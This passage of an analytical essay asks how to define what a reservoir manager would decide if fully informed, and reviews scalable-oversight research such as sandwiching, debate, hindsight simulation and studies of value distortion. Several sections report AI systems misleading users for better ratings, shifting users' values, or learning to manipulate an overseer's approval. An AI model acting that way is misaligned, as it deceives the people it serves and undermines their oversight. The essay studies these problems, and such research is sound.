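The method assumes that an uninformed farmer who learned more would come to think like informed farmers who resemble her in the ways the survey recorded. That could easily be wrong. The farmers who know a lot about the reservoir may have learned about it because they love birds, in which case teaching the others about it would not make them want to release the water. The estimated effect of knowledge would actually be a difference in values. Railton's suggestion that similar beliefs go with similar desires had the same weakness. Adding characteristics to the model helps only if somebody has measured the right ones.

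Even if the assumption holds, the method can't show that anyone has a single informed decision. A prediction that 60% of informed farmers would hold the water could mean that 60% would hold it and the other 40% would release it, regardless of how each became informed. It could also mean that every farmer might do either, depending on what she read first. The model gives the same figure in both cases because it averages over the different ways people happened to become informed.

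### Bringing people together to learn

Researchers can inform a small group of citizens instead of simulating an informed public. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of citizens and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in moderated small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again.

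America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care. Fishkin, Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and Norman Bradburn reported in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted to require undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the US legally fell from almost 80% to about 40%. The researchers gave the same survey to a control group who stayed at home, so national news that week can't explain the changes.

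An experiment in Colorado had the opposite result. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie report on 63 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. People from the same city met in small groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group became more alike, even when people gave them anonymously.

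The Colorado groups had no balanced briefing, no experts to question and much less time, so they probably ended the day far from fully informed. Their result therefore doesn't establish that deliberation can lead to any conclusion at all. If they heard mostly arguments for one side, a designer could reject their process for that reason, without considering the conclusions it produced. But the two events also differed in who took part, and better briefing material wouldn't remove that difference. The manager might read the same balanced report and then discuss it with six farmers, six birdwatchers or three of each, and a designer who wants her to consult others has to choose which group.

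Neither event shows what the same person would have thought after a different deliberation. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie did not send anyone from Boulder to a group in Colorado Springs, and all the participants in Texas went through the same version of the weekend. The control group shows that this version changed people's minds. Testing whether another version would have changed them in the same direction would require a second weekend, with different but equally fair materials and new groups drawn from the same population. Even if the averages matched, some people could have moved in opposite directions.

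Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) came closest to such a test in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*. They ran a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, on whether to expand the local airport and whether neighbouring towns should share tax revenue. They randomly assigned participants to discuss either the airport or taxes first. At the midpoint, each half of the participants had discussed only one topic, so the researchers could separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing materials and of being invited. Discussion changed opinions about tax sharing much more than opinions about the airport.

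This design mainly measures what discussion adds. Both halves had covered both topics by the end, so comparing their final opinions can also show whether the order of topics matters. But the researchers didn't vary the order of facts and arguments within a topic, which would matter most to a manager who could hear about either the farms or the birds first.

Farrar and colleagues had expected opinions to change less on the airport than on sharing tax revenue, because the airport had long been a local controversy and few people had thought about revenue sharing. People who have argued about a question for years have probably already heard most of what they would hear in a weekend of discussion, although they may also have become too stubborn to listen. If the pattern holds for overseers, the manager's views about farms and birds may be fairly steady after twenty springs at the dam. A briefing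 would influence her more on a question she had never considered until the AI raised it.

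## How AI oversight studies decide what the right answer was

To test whether an AI defers well at the reservoir, researchers would need to know what the manager would decide with full information, so that they could score the AI against that decision. Researchers in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, face the same difficulty. They have no fully informed overseer to consult, so they have to set the right answer for each study some other way, and the method they choose limits which decisions the results apply to.

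### Questions with an answer key

The most common approach is to ask a question that the researchers can answer and the overseer can't. In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested in 2022, a non-expert supervises a model that is more capable than she is, and an expert, standing in for the fully informed overseer, evaluates the result. According to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the measure of success is the gap between what the model achieves under the non-expert and under the expert.

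In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that year that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. When there is a hidden text, the judge lacks a fact that the debaters have, and the researchers can look it up afterwards.

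Later experiments turned to topics on which people already have strong views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether a claim about the disease was true, spent three rounds with either two AI debaters or one consultant, and judged the claim again. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultants could persuade people of both truths and falsehoods. People who had been wrong switched to the right answer in 74.7% of sessions where the consultant argued for the truth, but people who had been right kept their answer in only 49.3% of sessions where the consultant argued for a falsehood.

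These claims were controversial, but each had a right answer. Rahman and colleagues chose them from a dataset in which experts had checked every claim against scientific articles, keeping only those that reliable sources could verify. Such sources can verify a claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones, but they can't settle whether a city should require masks, because that also depends on how much inconvenience a given reduction in illness is worth.

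Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote their own answer key for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. For each of ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. Human judges chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among judges who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started below 50%, so its members would also have improved by choosing at random the second time. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, and if that many judges all guessed, they would score at least 57.6% about 9% of the time.

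Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. On panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and an incorrect one 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and an incorrect one 27.8% of the time. A designer who wants the overseer to consult others could therefore prefer a mixed group, but we can see its advantage only because we know which answers were correct. If seven people discussed what to do with a sound spillway and the minority gave in, we would have no answer key to check whether they had learned something or got tired of arguing.

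Researchers who have an answer key can also use it to judge which way of informing people is better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people AI assistants to help them check factual claims. People relied too heavily on an assistant that showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Similarly, if two briefings led people to different conclusions about the spillway, researchers could choose the briefing that led more people to the correct one. They have no such test for two accurate briefings that lead the manager to different decisions about the barley and the birds.

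Researchers can also evaluate an AI without anyone who knows the whole answer. For tasks beyond any single expert, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses labels that identify only a wrong answer. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time will give the ruled-out answer about 10% of the time, so researchers can estimate its error rate by tripling that figure. This works only if exactly one answer is right. An engineer can rule out holding water behind a failing spillway, but if the spillway is sound, there may be no action for a specialist to rule out.

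Even for questions of fact, it is unclear whether debate and similar methods add much in practice. Consultancy does badly partly because researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses a tougher comparison, open consultancy, in which a person consults the model and nobody assigns it a side. In two studies, none of the oversight methods tested had an overall advantage over open consultancy, and the researchers knew of no public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which one had. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

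### Questions without an answer key

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested debate on moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four AI models argued the questions before a weaker model acting as judge. The questions had no agreed right side, so the researchers couldn't calculate the judge's accuracy and instead recorded how often each side won. Models were more persuasive when defending positions they already held. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage.

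A win rate measures persuasion, and in the trials on British policy questions, false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones. Because speaking second is an advantage, the same debate may also produce different verdicts depending on who speaks last. A judge might hold the water when the farms' advocate speaks last and release it when the birds' advocate does, having heard both sides in full each time. Having both advocates speak at the same time, as in some of these debates, would remove only one influence on the judge.

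The choice of which questions to keep also matters. Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions, reworded them, and discarded any on which at least one of the four models was inconsistent, leaving 145. Discarding the others made sense in a study of how models argue for what they believe, but a study of whether informed decisions are well defined would need to keep them.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together, instead of competing, to reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This would work well if the farmers' adviser and the birdwatchers' adviser disagreed about how often it storms in April, but the judge would have nothing to verify if the only remaining disagreement was about how much a breeding season is worth.

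Another option is to score the AI against what a particular person wants. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* uses a version of sandwiching in which a user can't fully specify what she wants from a piece of software, and an expert judges how well the finished document matches her intent. Different users can have different right answers. But this method requires the user to have an intent, and the manager may not have one until the AI asks how much she values a breeding season.

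Li and colleagues define the goal as whatever standard the person or institution in charge has set, and treat the right to revise that standard as a separate matter. Once the manager has said that the farms must not lose more than a tenth of their summer water, an AI can be right or wrong about whether a plan respects that limit. The same is true of any other preference she has stated clearly enough to apply, but not of preferences she has never had to form.

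### Judging after the outcome

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that people rate advice partly by the results they expect from it, and the AI can influence those expectations. A shop's chatbot might earn a high rating by telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. Liang and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which a model simulates what happens after the customer acts on the advice, and the evaluator sees the simulated result before rating the advice.

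In their mathematics, θ stands for the person's preferences and EU(s; θ) for the utility she can expect if the world is in state s. The two kinds of feedback then estimate different averages:

- Immediate feedback: the average of EU(s; θ) over the states that the person *believes* the world may be in after the conversation.
- Hindsight feedback: the average of EU(s; θ) over the states that the *simulation* gives.

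An AI can raise the first average, but not the second, by misleading her. This holds even if the AI runs the simulation itself, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the AI told her. But both averages use the same θ, so the method corrects her beliefs while assuming that her preferences stay fixed.

Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots with simulated customers and evaluators, then tested them on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and questioned a chatbot about items whose features were hidden. They decided whether to buy, rated the service, learned whether the item they had bought met the requirement, and then rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret. Utility was −1 for an item that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest item that met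 it.

| Training | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| RLHS | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that hindsight helps when an evaluator lacks a fact. However, the researchers chose each participant's requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and nothing that happened after the purchase could change it.

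The manager might change her mind in that way. Suppose the AI simulates the summer after each decision about a sound spillway. If she holds the water, she spends the summer among grateful farmers, and afterwards she rates holding 5 and releasing 2. If she releases it, she spends the summer watching the birds breed, and afterwards she rates releasing 5 and holding 2. Both actions then score 5 in hindsight, even though each later manager thinks the other action would have been a mistake. If the farmers were slightly less grateful and she rated holding 4 after holding, the AI would learn to release the water, because releasing does more to make her approve of what it did. Carroll and colleagues gave the same reason for criticising the rule that counts only a person's final scores. The AI could instead show the present manager both simulated summers before she rates either, but the simulations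 would then be part of her route.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to judging an AI by outcomes at all. In negligence cases, courts ask what someone could have known at the time, and Großmann thinks we should likewise assess an AI against a target fixed in advance. Otherwise, people could describe almost any harm afterwards as something they never intended, and it is unclear how long they should wait before judging. If the manager releases the water on a sound forecast and a freak drought follows, she will wish she had held it, but her regret isn't evidence that the AI misread her values. But a target fixed in advance ignores anything she later learns about her values. Großmann also accepts that AI systems may change the values by which people judge them, so designers would still have to decide when to update the target.

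### Raters who disagree

When people disagree about an answer, researchers often treat the majority's view as correct. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues showed in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021) how much this can inflate a system's measured accuracy. Suppose ten people rate each of 100 online comments as toxic or harmless. They all agree on 50 of the comments and split six to four on the rest. A program that always sides with the majority scores 100% when judged against the majority's view, but it matches only 80% of the individual ratings.

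Some of the dissent will be accidental. Gordon and colleagues estimated how consistently people rate the same item, used this to separate stable opinions from noise, and scored programs against the stable opinions. In the invented example, if one of the four dissenters on each contested comment actually agreed with the majority and had answered by mistake, the program would match 85% of stable opinions. With this scoring, a program's result on a real set of comments fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) was a later competition on learning from disagreements, and some researchers now score systems against the whole distribution of answers.

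This approach suits a group whose members have settled but conflicting views, such as a dam committee made up of farmers and birdwatchers. It is less useful for a single overseer without a settled view. Asking people to rate the same comment twice in the same wording shows only whether they are consistent when the question is presented that way. If the manager's decision depends on the order of the items on her form, her opinion would count as stable as long as the form never changed. To tell whether the stability comes from her preference or from the form, researchers would have to change the order between ratings.

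### How to recognise an authentic value

In ordinary use, people have no set requirement or answer key. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, over about a week in December 2025. They define an AI as disempowering someone to the extent that it leads her towards false beliefs, inauthentic value judgments, or actions that conflict with her values. They imagine a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows that the forest matters ecologically, but an AI pressures her into adopting, without noticing, the view that economic needs should come first, so her judgment is inauthentic even though she has the facts right.

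Sharma and colleagues define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, and they think each person has to discover her own. They acknowledge that a transcript usually doesn't reveal these values, so they mainly measure the *potential* for distortion. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. For value judgments, "none" means the AI helps the user clarify her own values. The rating is moderate if she regularly lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, and severe if she systematically hands over her moral judgment. The ratings therefore depend on who makes the judgment, not on whether the AI's verdict matches the one she would have reached alone.

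Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. For value judgments, the severe rate was lower, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. These rates are approximate. The AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, being one level off can mean confusing a moderate case with a severe one.

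The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, and found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. They detected no distorted value judgments in this sample. The main signs of a distorted judgment or action are regret and resentment, as when a user sends a message that Claude drafted and then writes, "I should have listened to my own intuition." A user who was happy with a change in her values would express neither, whether Claude had manipulated her or helped her see what she cared about. Sharma and colleagues accept that distortion can happen without such signs, and compare it to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise only years later.

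Treating regret as a sign of distortion also means trusting the user's judgment at the time she feels regret. A user might send a message ending a relationship, regret it that evening, and be glad of it a year later. Her conversation would count as evidence of distortion only because she last wrote to Claude that evening.

User approval is no better as a guide. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they had adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of distorted value judgments or actions got lower ratings, but those signs often include regret, so the low ratings are not independent evidence of distortion.

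### The standards that developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents describing how their models should behave, and Sharma and colleagues note that AI developers often generate training data from such documents. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI relies mainly on instructions that people have actually given. It ranks its own rules above instructions from developers who build on its models, and those developers' instructions above users'. It also asks the model to follow the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording.

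Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and partly written by Carlsmith, combines several standards. Claude should work out what a person wants now, including the goal behind her request. It should not take high-stakes actions on its own if the people it answers to have prohibited them or would prohibit them if asked. When deciding whether someone relies on it too much, it should consider whether she would, on reflection, endorse that reliance.

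"Would prohibit if asked" is hypothetical, but it concerns an overseer much like the actual one. If the AI plans to release the water because of sensor readings that the manager hasn't seen, her answer may depend on whether the question mentions them. If the spillway is sound, her answer may depend on how the question is worded. Carlsmith pointed out that actually asking her doesn't remove that problem.

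"On reflection" is an idealization, since a manager might endorse one decision after an evening's reflection and a different one after a month at the wetland. The phrase is most useful where almost any amount of reflection would lead to the same answer. For example, some users in Sharma and colleagues' study asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and few of them would need much reflection to decide whether they wanted to depend on Claude for that.

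## Reference standards that do not need a single right answer

An AI can still make a clear mistake even when the manager would reach different decisions after different kinds of reflection. Suppose spring comes early at the reservoir, the spillway is sound, and a first flood has already brought the birds in to nest. Releasing all the water now would drown the nests and ruin the barley. Releasing part of it would keep the wetland wet until the chicks can fly, but the farms would lose some of their crop.

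Suppose also that each month away changes the weight the manager gives the wetland as it did in the earlier invented example. Four routes might then lead to these rankings:

| Route | Weight on the wetland | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A month on the farms | 0.25 | hold, part, release |
| A month at the wetland, then one on the farms | 0.375 | hold, part, release |
| A month on the farms, then one at the wetland | 0.625 | part, hold, release |
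| A month at the wetland | 0.75 | part, hold, release |

Holding the water ranks first on two routes and a partial release ranks first on two, so the manager has no single informed decision. But a full release ranks last on every route because it harms both farms and birds, so an AI that released all the water would be wrong. To score the AI's decision, a designer needs a reference standard, which is an answer to compare it with or a procedure that yields one. At least five kinds of standard don't assume that every decision has one right answer.

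### Agreement across routes

Economists face a similar problem when people's choices depend on how a shop or a form presents the options. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, separate a person's options from "ancillary conditions". These are features of the situation that may affect her choice but that a planner deciding for her should ignore, such as the time of day, the labels on the options or a number she has just seen. Option x is unambiguously chosen over option y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

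If the four routes count as ancillary conditions, holding and partial release are both unambiguously chosen over full release. Neither is unambiguously chosen over the other, because she picks each on two routes. The AI therefore errs if it releases all the water, but not if it holds the water or releases part of it.

The manager contradicted herself only if "holding after a month on the farms" and "holding after a month at the wetland" are the same option. Bernheim and Rangel argue against drawing distinctions like this, because if we wrote every circumstance into the options, each option would be available only once, and no choice could guide any other. They suggest leaving out whatever changes when somebody else makes the decision. The barley gets the same water whether the manager or the AI sets the gates, but only the manager spent a month away, so the month is left out of the options.

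Because this standard compares options in pairs, it can accept a compromise that nobody would choose first. In the original case of the sound spillway, suppose that after a month on the farms the manager would prefer holding the water to releasing part of it, and releasing part to releasing it all, and that a month at the wetland would reverse her ranking. She would never choose a partial release from all three options. But after the farms she would choose it over a full release if she couldn't hold the water, and after the wetland she would choose it over holding if she couldn't release everything. No option is unambiguously chosen over a partial release, so an AI that released part of the water would pass. Bernheim and Rangel defend a similar result with the example of a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. They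 think her choices give some support to both strawberry jam and taking nothing.

The standard can also handle the manager whose preferences ran in a circle, where she preferred holding to a partial release, a partial release to a full release, and a full release to holding. She has to choose something when she has all three options. If she chooses a partial release, holding is no longer unambiguously chosen over it, which breaks the circle. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the relation "unambiguously chosen over" never forms a circle, provided that we know what she would choose from every possible set of options.

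Their advice for the comparisons that stay open is to "live with whatever ambiguity remains". The AI still has to set the gates by evening, and it could toss a coin, ask the manager or follow last year's practice. Any of these would meet the standard.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that any standard that settles more comparisons must overrule some choice the person makes in a situation that counts. A designer who wants to settle more can instead count fewer situations, which may settle more comparisons and never settles fewer. Adding situations has the opposite effect. If the designer admitted one route on which the manager came to resent both farmers and birdwatchers and released everything out of spite, even the full release would become acceptable. Bernheim and Rangel recognise that choices across all conceivable situations might conflict too much to be a useful guide, and they suggest removing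 situations that confuse or manipulate people.

How much the standard settles therefore depends on which routes the designer allows. Gabriel's point about harmful ends implies that every route could still lead to the same bad decision.

### Listening harder for "no" than for "yes"

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. The AI would follow people's extrapolated wishes only as far as those wishes agreed. He described three ways in which such an extrapolation can become unreliable:

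- Spread is unpredictability. There is spread if someone might or might not want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can work out in advance.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't.
- Distance is the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now.

In the nest case, there is spread between holding and releasing part if nobody can say which route the manager would take, and muddle if she would regret either decision once the AI had carried it out. Neither spread nor muddle affects the full release. The distance is short because she would understand at once why nobody should drown the nests.

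Yudkowsky would require much more agreement before an AI brings something about than before it prevents something. In his example, there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to encourage everyone to fill their lives with them. Likewise, the reservoir AI could be confident that it shouldn't release everything without being confident that it should release part.

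Yudkowsky says that when spread and muddle are too high, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. However, waiting with the gates shut means holding the water. That is acceptable in the case of the nests, but not if the spillway would survive only a small overflow, because holding is then the only action that every route ruled out.

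The standard also needs a measure of agreement. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, and thought a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one among 60%. But he called spread, muddle and distance ad hoc and expected to replace them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, proposes that the AI act to whatever extent most people would predictably want the same things. It suggests that nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagree about other things.

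### A named procedure

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new test when no perfect test exists to check it against. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the example of depression, which doctors usually diagnose by asking questions and observing the patient. Infections can also be hard to confirm, because a laboratory culture may not contain the bacterium, or the bacterium may fail to grow. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews the methods for such cases and sorts them into four main groups.

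One method is a composite reference standard, which combines several imperfect tests by a stated rule. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* says researchers often use one for pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, combining cultures of blood, sputum and other samples.

The choice of rule can change a test's score considerably. In an invented example, 50 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and a new test identifies exactly those 50. An old culture test finds 40 of them, and a second old test finds 36, including 30 of the same 40. Neither old test gives false alarms. If a patient counts as ill when either old test is positive, the reference finds 46 cases, so four of the new test's correct diagnoses count as wrong and it scores 96%. If both old tests have to be positive, the reference finds only 30 cases and the new test scores 80%.

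A designer could likewise define the manager's informed decision by a procedure. The manager might read a ten-page briefing that alternates between the farms and the birds, sleep on it, and write down her decision by noon. This fixes one route and one idealization in D(F, r, z), and the right answer is whatever she decides. Depending on the procedure, holding could be correct and a partial release an error, or the reverse. The procedure also needs a rule, such as a coin toss, in case she has no preference by noon.

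This is the easiest standard to apply. Other researchers can repeat the procedure, and if a developer publishes it before the test, nobody can change the right answers after seeing the results. But the medical version has an advantage over the manager's, because a patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, so researchers can ask how often the reference is wrong and correct for its errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes ways to make this correction when researchers know the reference's error rates. It also mentions latent class models, which infer patients' true condition from the pattern of their test results. Both approaches assume that the patient has a true disease status.

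If two equally fair briefings would lead the manager to different decisions, there is no single informed decision to measure either briefing against. It would therefore make no sense to say that one of them leads to the wrong decision 10% of the time.

The same problem can arise when a panel settles disagreements by adding another member. If two doctors disagree and a third decides, researchers may record the third doctor's answer as the truth. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, recommend treating it as one more expert's opinion, because a different third doctor might have decided the other way. Similarly, a designer who uses a named procedure should report that the AI matches the manager's decision after a particular briefing, not that it does what she would want if fully informed.

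### A distribution of judgments

Researchers can keep the disagreement between experts instead of choosing one answer. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, apply this approach to AI systems that diagnose skin conditions. In medical datasets, several experts often provide differential diagnoses, which are lists of conditions that might explain what they see. *Model Evaluations under Uncertain Ground Truth*, a talk summary from Warwick Business School, points out that each list reflects one expert's uncertainty, and that disagreement between experts adds further uncertainty.

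Stutz and colleagues attribute the uncertainty about the right answer to unreliable annotations and the limited information available to annotators. They warn that researchers who ignore this uncertainty can overestimate how well a system will perform, just as majority labels inflated the scores of programs that rated online comments.

*Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) studies systems that give a set of possible answers instead of one. Conformal prediction makes these sets large enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 72%. When the researchers sized the sets using labels that experts had effectively voted on, the sets fell short of the chosen rate by 10% on average, measured against the experts' own annotations. They closed the gap by sampling from the range of expert opinion instead.

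For the reservoir with the nests, the four routes give 50% for holding, 50% for a partial release and 0% for a full release. An AI that predicted these shares would score well, while one that was 90% sure of holding would be overconfident. An AI could also correctly answer with a set, "hold or release part".

However, the AI still has to set the gates, and the distribution doesn't determine how. If the AI always takes the most common decision, a split of 51 to 49 has the same effect as unanimity. If it chooses at random in proportion to each decision's share, it will sometimes take an action that very few routes support.

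The shares also depend on which routes the designer counts. If the designer added three routes that favoured the farms, five of the seven routes, or 71%, would lead to holding, although nothing about the manager had changed. Dermatology researchers can at least try to sample from all qualified dermatologists, but there is no comparable population of routes, and no obvious reason to count a month on the farms once rather than three times.

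### What the present overseer authorises

A designer could also let the manager, as she is now, decide how the AI should handle open cases. The AI's action is right if it follows a procedure she has authorised. For example, she might tell it never to drown nests and to choose the partial release whenever her informed judgments would conflict. With the nests in place, the AI should release part of the water, and holding would be an error. If her instructions don't cover the case, the AI has to ask her or use a fallback she has approved.

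This resembles Horne's proposal that the actual person choose which of her ideal selves to trust, except that here she authorises a procedure and doesn't have to survey any ideal selves. She can also authorise the whole procedure at once instead of approving small improvements one at a time.

But her choice of procedure may be no better informed than her choice about the gates. Bernheim and Rangel discuss whether people can resolve their own conflicting choices by making a further choice between them. Suppose someone would choose cake over fruit when the food arrives, but fruit over cake the day before. She has to say which choice should count before the food arrives, so she makes that decision at a distance from the cake too. Her answer is therefore not neutral evidence about whether distance makes her wiser or less able to appreciate cake. We would need another reason to give it priority,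 and asking her to make a further choice would raise the same problem.

Bernheim and Rangel conclude that it is hard to justify deferring to such higher-level choices if choice is the only evidence we use. That seems right, but a designer may have a different reason to defer, because the manager has been given the authority to decide. Li and colleagues distinguish between clarifying an existing intention, which only supplies information, and setting or revising a goal, which requires authority under an institution's rules. They propose that when goals are open, AI should contribute analysis and advice while the person with authority decides. On this view, the manager's instruction about open cases counts because the dam authority appointed her, not because she is the best judge of what her informed self would want.

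The institution also remains responsible. Li and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected the argument.

Authorisation doesn't guarantee that the manager knows what she is authorising. Yudkowsky thinks that if his friend Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, someone trying to help Fred should accept that. But he wouldn't say the same of a genie that warned Fred about a dangerous wish and then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing. This is partly because the genie is far more powerful than a friend. An AI that controls the water above a valley may be closer to the genie, so a designer might not let the manager authorise holding water behind a failing spillway, however firmly she insisted.

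The manager may also change her instructions. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. She authorised both instructions, so the standard needs a rule about when a later instruction can cancel an earlier one. If the manager tells the AI in March to protect the birds whatever she says in May, and in May she tells it not to, it is not obvious which instruction it should follow.

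Finally, other people may deny that the manager has the right to decide. Li and colleagues leave the legitimacy of a goal outside their framework, for society to judge. A farmer who lost his crop could accept that she had authorised the release and still think the valley's residents should have made the choice.

### Correct facts and actual values

The AI might instead keep the manager's present values and correct only her factual beliefs. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. He wants the diamond, so a helper who knows where it is has a reason to give him box B.

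Bernheim and Rangel also define mistakes narrowly. They count a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood which options she had and her choices in clearer situations contradict it. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and are hit by traffic coming from the right. The visitors are mistaken about the traffic, but they still prefer to stay alive. To identify such mistakes, Bernheim and Rangel would use evidence other than choices. For instance, someone might choose differently after receiving part of the description in writing. We should disregard that choice if we learn that the room was dark.

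At the reservoir, this standard rules out a full release as soon as the AI knows about the nests, because the manager already cares about farms and birds. It can also avoid one problem with routes, which is that informing the manager may change her values. The AI can combine the facts about harvests and nests with the trade-offs she accepts now, without sending her anywhere or even briefing her. But as with Shemmer's limit on what an informed self may recommend, the choice between holding the water and a partial release stays open unless she already has a settled view about how much barley a breeding season is worth.

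The standard works only if we can separate the overseer's beliefs from her values. Tong's warehouse model separates them, but Carroll and colleagues' cognitive state combines them, so a designer who used the cognitive state would first have to decide how to divide it into beliefs and values.

It may sometimes be impossible to separate the manager's factual beliefs from her values. Suppose she wants to keep a promise that she believes her grandfather made to the farmers, and the AI finds records showing that he never made it. The AI can't correct the belief and leave the value alone, because what she values is keeping that promise. If she learned the truth, she might care less about the farmers, or she might find that the promise had only been her way of explaining why she cared about them. The records can't show which would happen, and asking her would put her on a route.

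The designer would also have to settle the earlier dispute about whether the facts include what a failed crop is like for a family.

Even where the division is possible, relying on someone's present values preserves any prejudices among them, as with Shemmer's bigot. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of at the start and acts on that. If he first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Updating its model of him later may not help, because by then the chatbot may have influenced him to endorse the same patterns again.

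### Scoring an AI when some answers are open

Elangovan and colleagues show that a single accuracy score can obscure how much results depend on whether experts agree. They used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each examined for signs of disease, and treated the majority's answer as correct. They scored three other radiologists and several AI models against that answer. Where the five agreed, the other radiologists matched their answer about 95% of the time. Where the five split three to two, the figure was 63%, close to the 60% we would expect from someone who sided with the majority as often as the five did.

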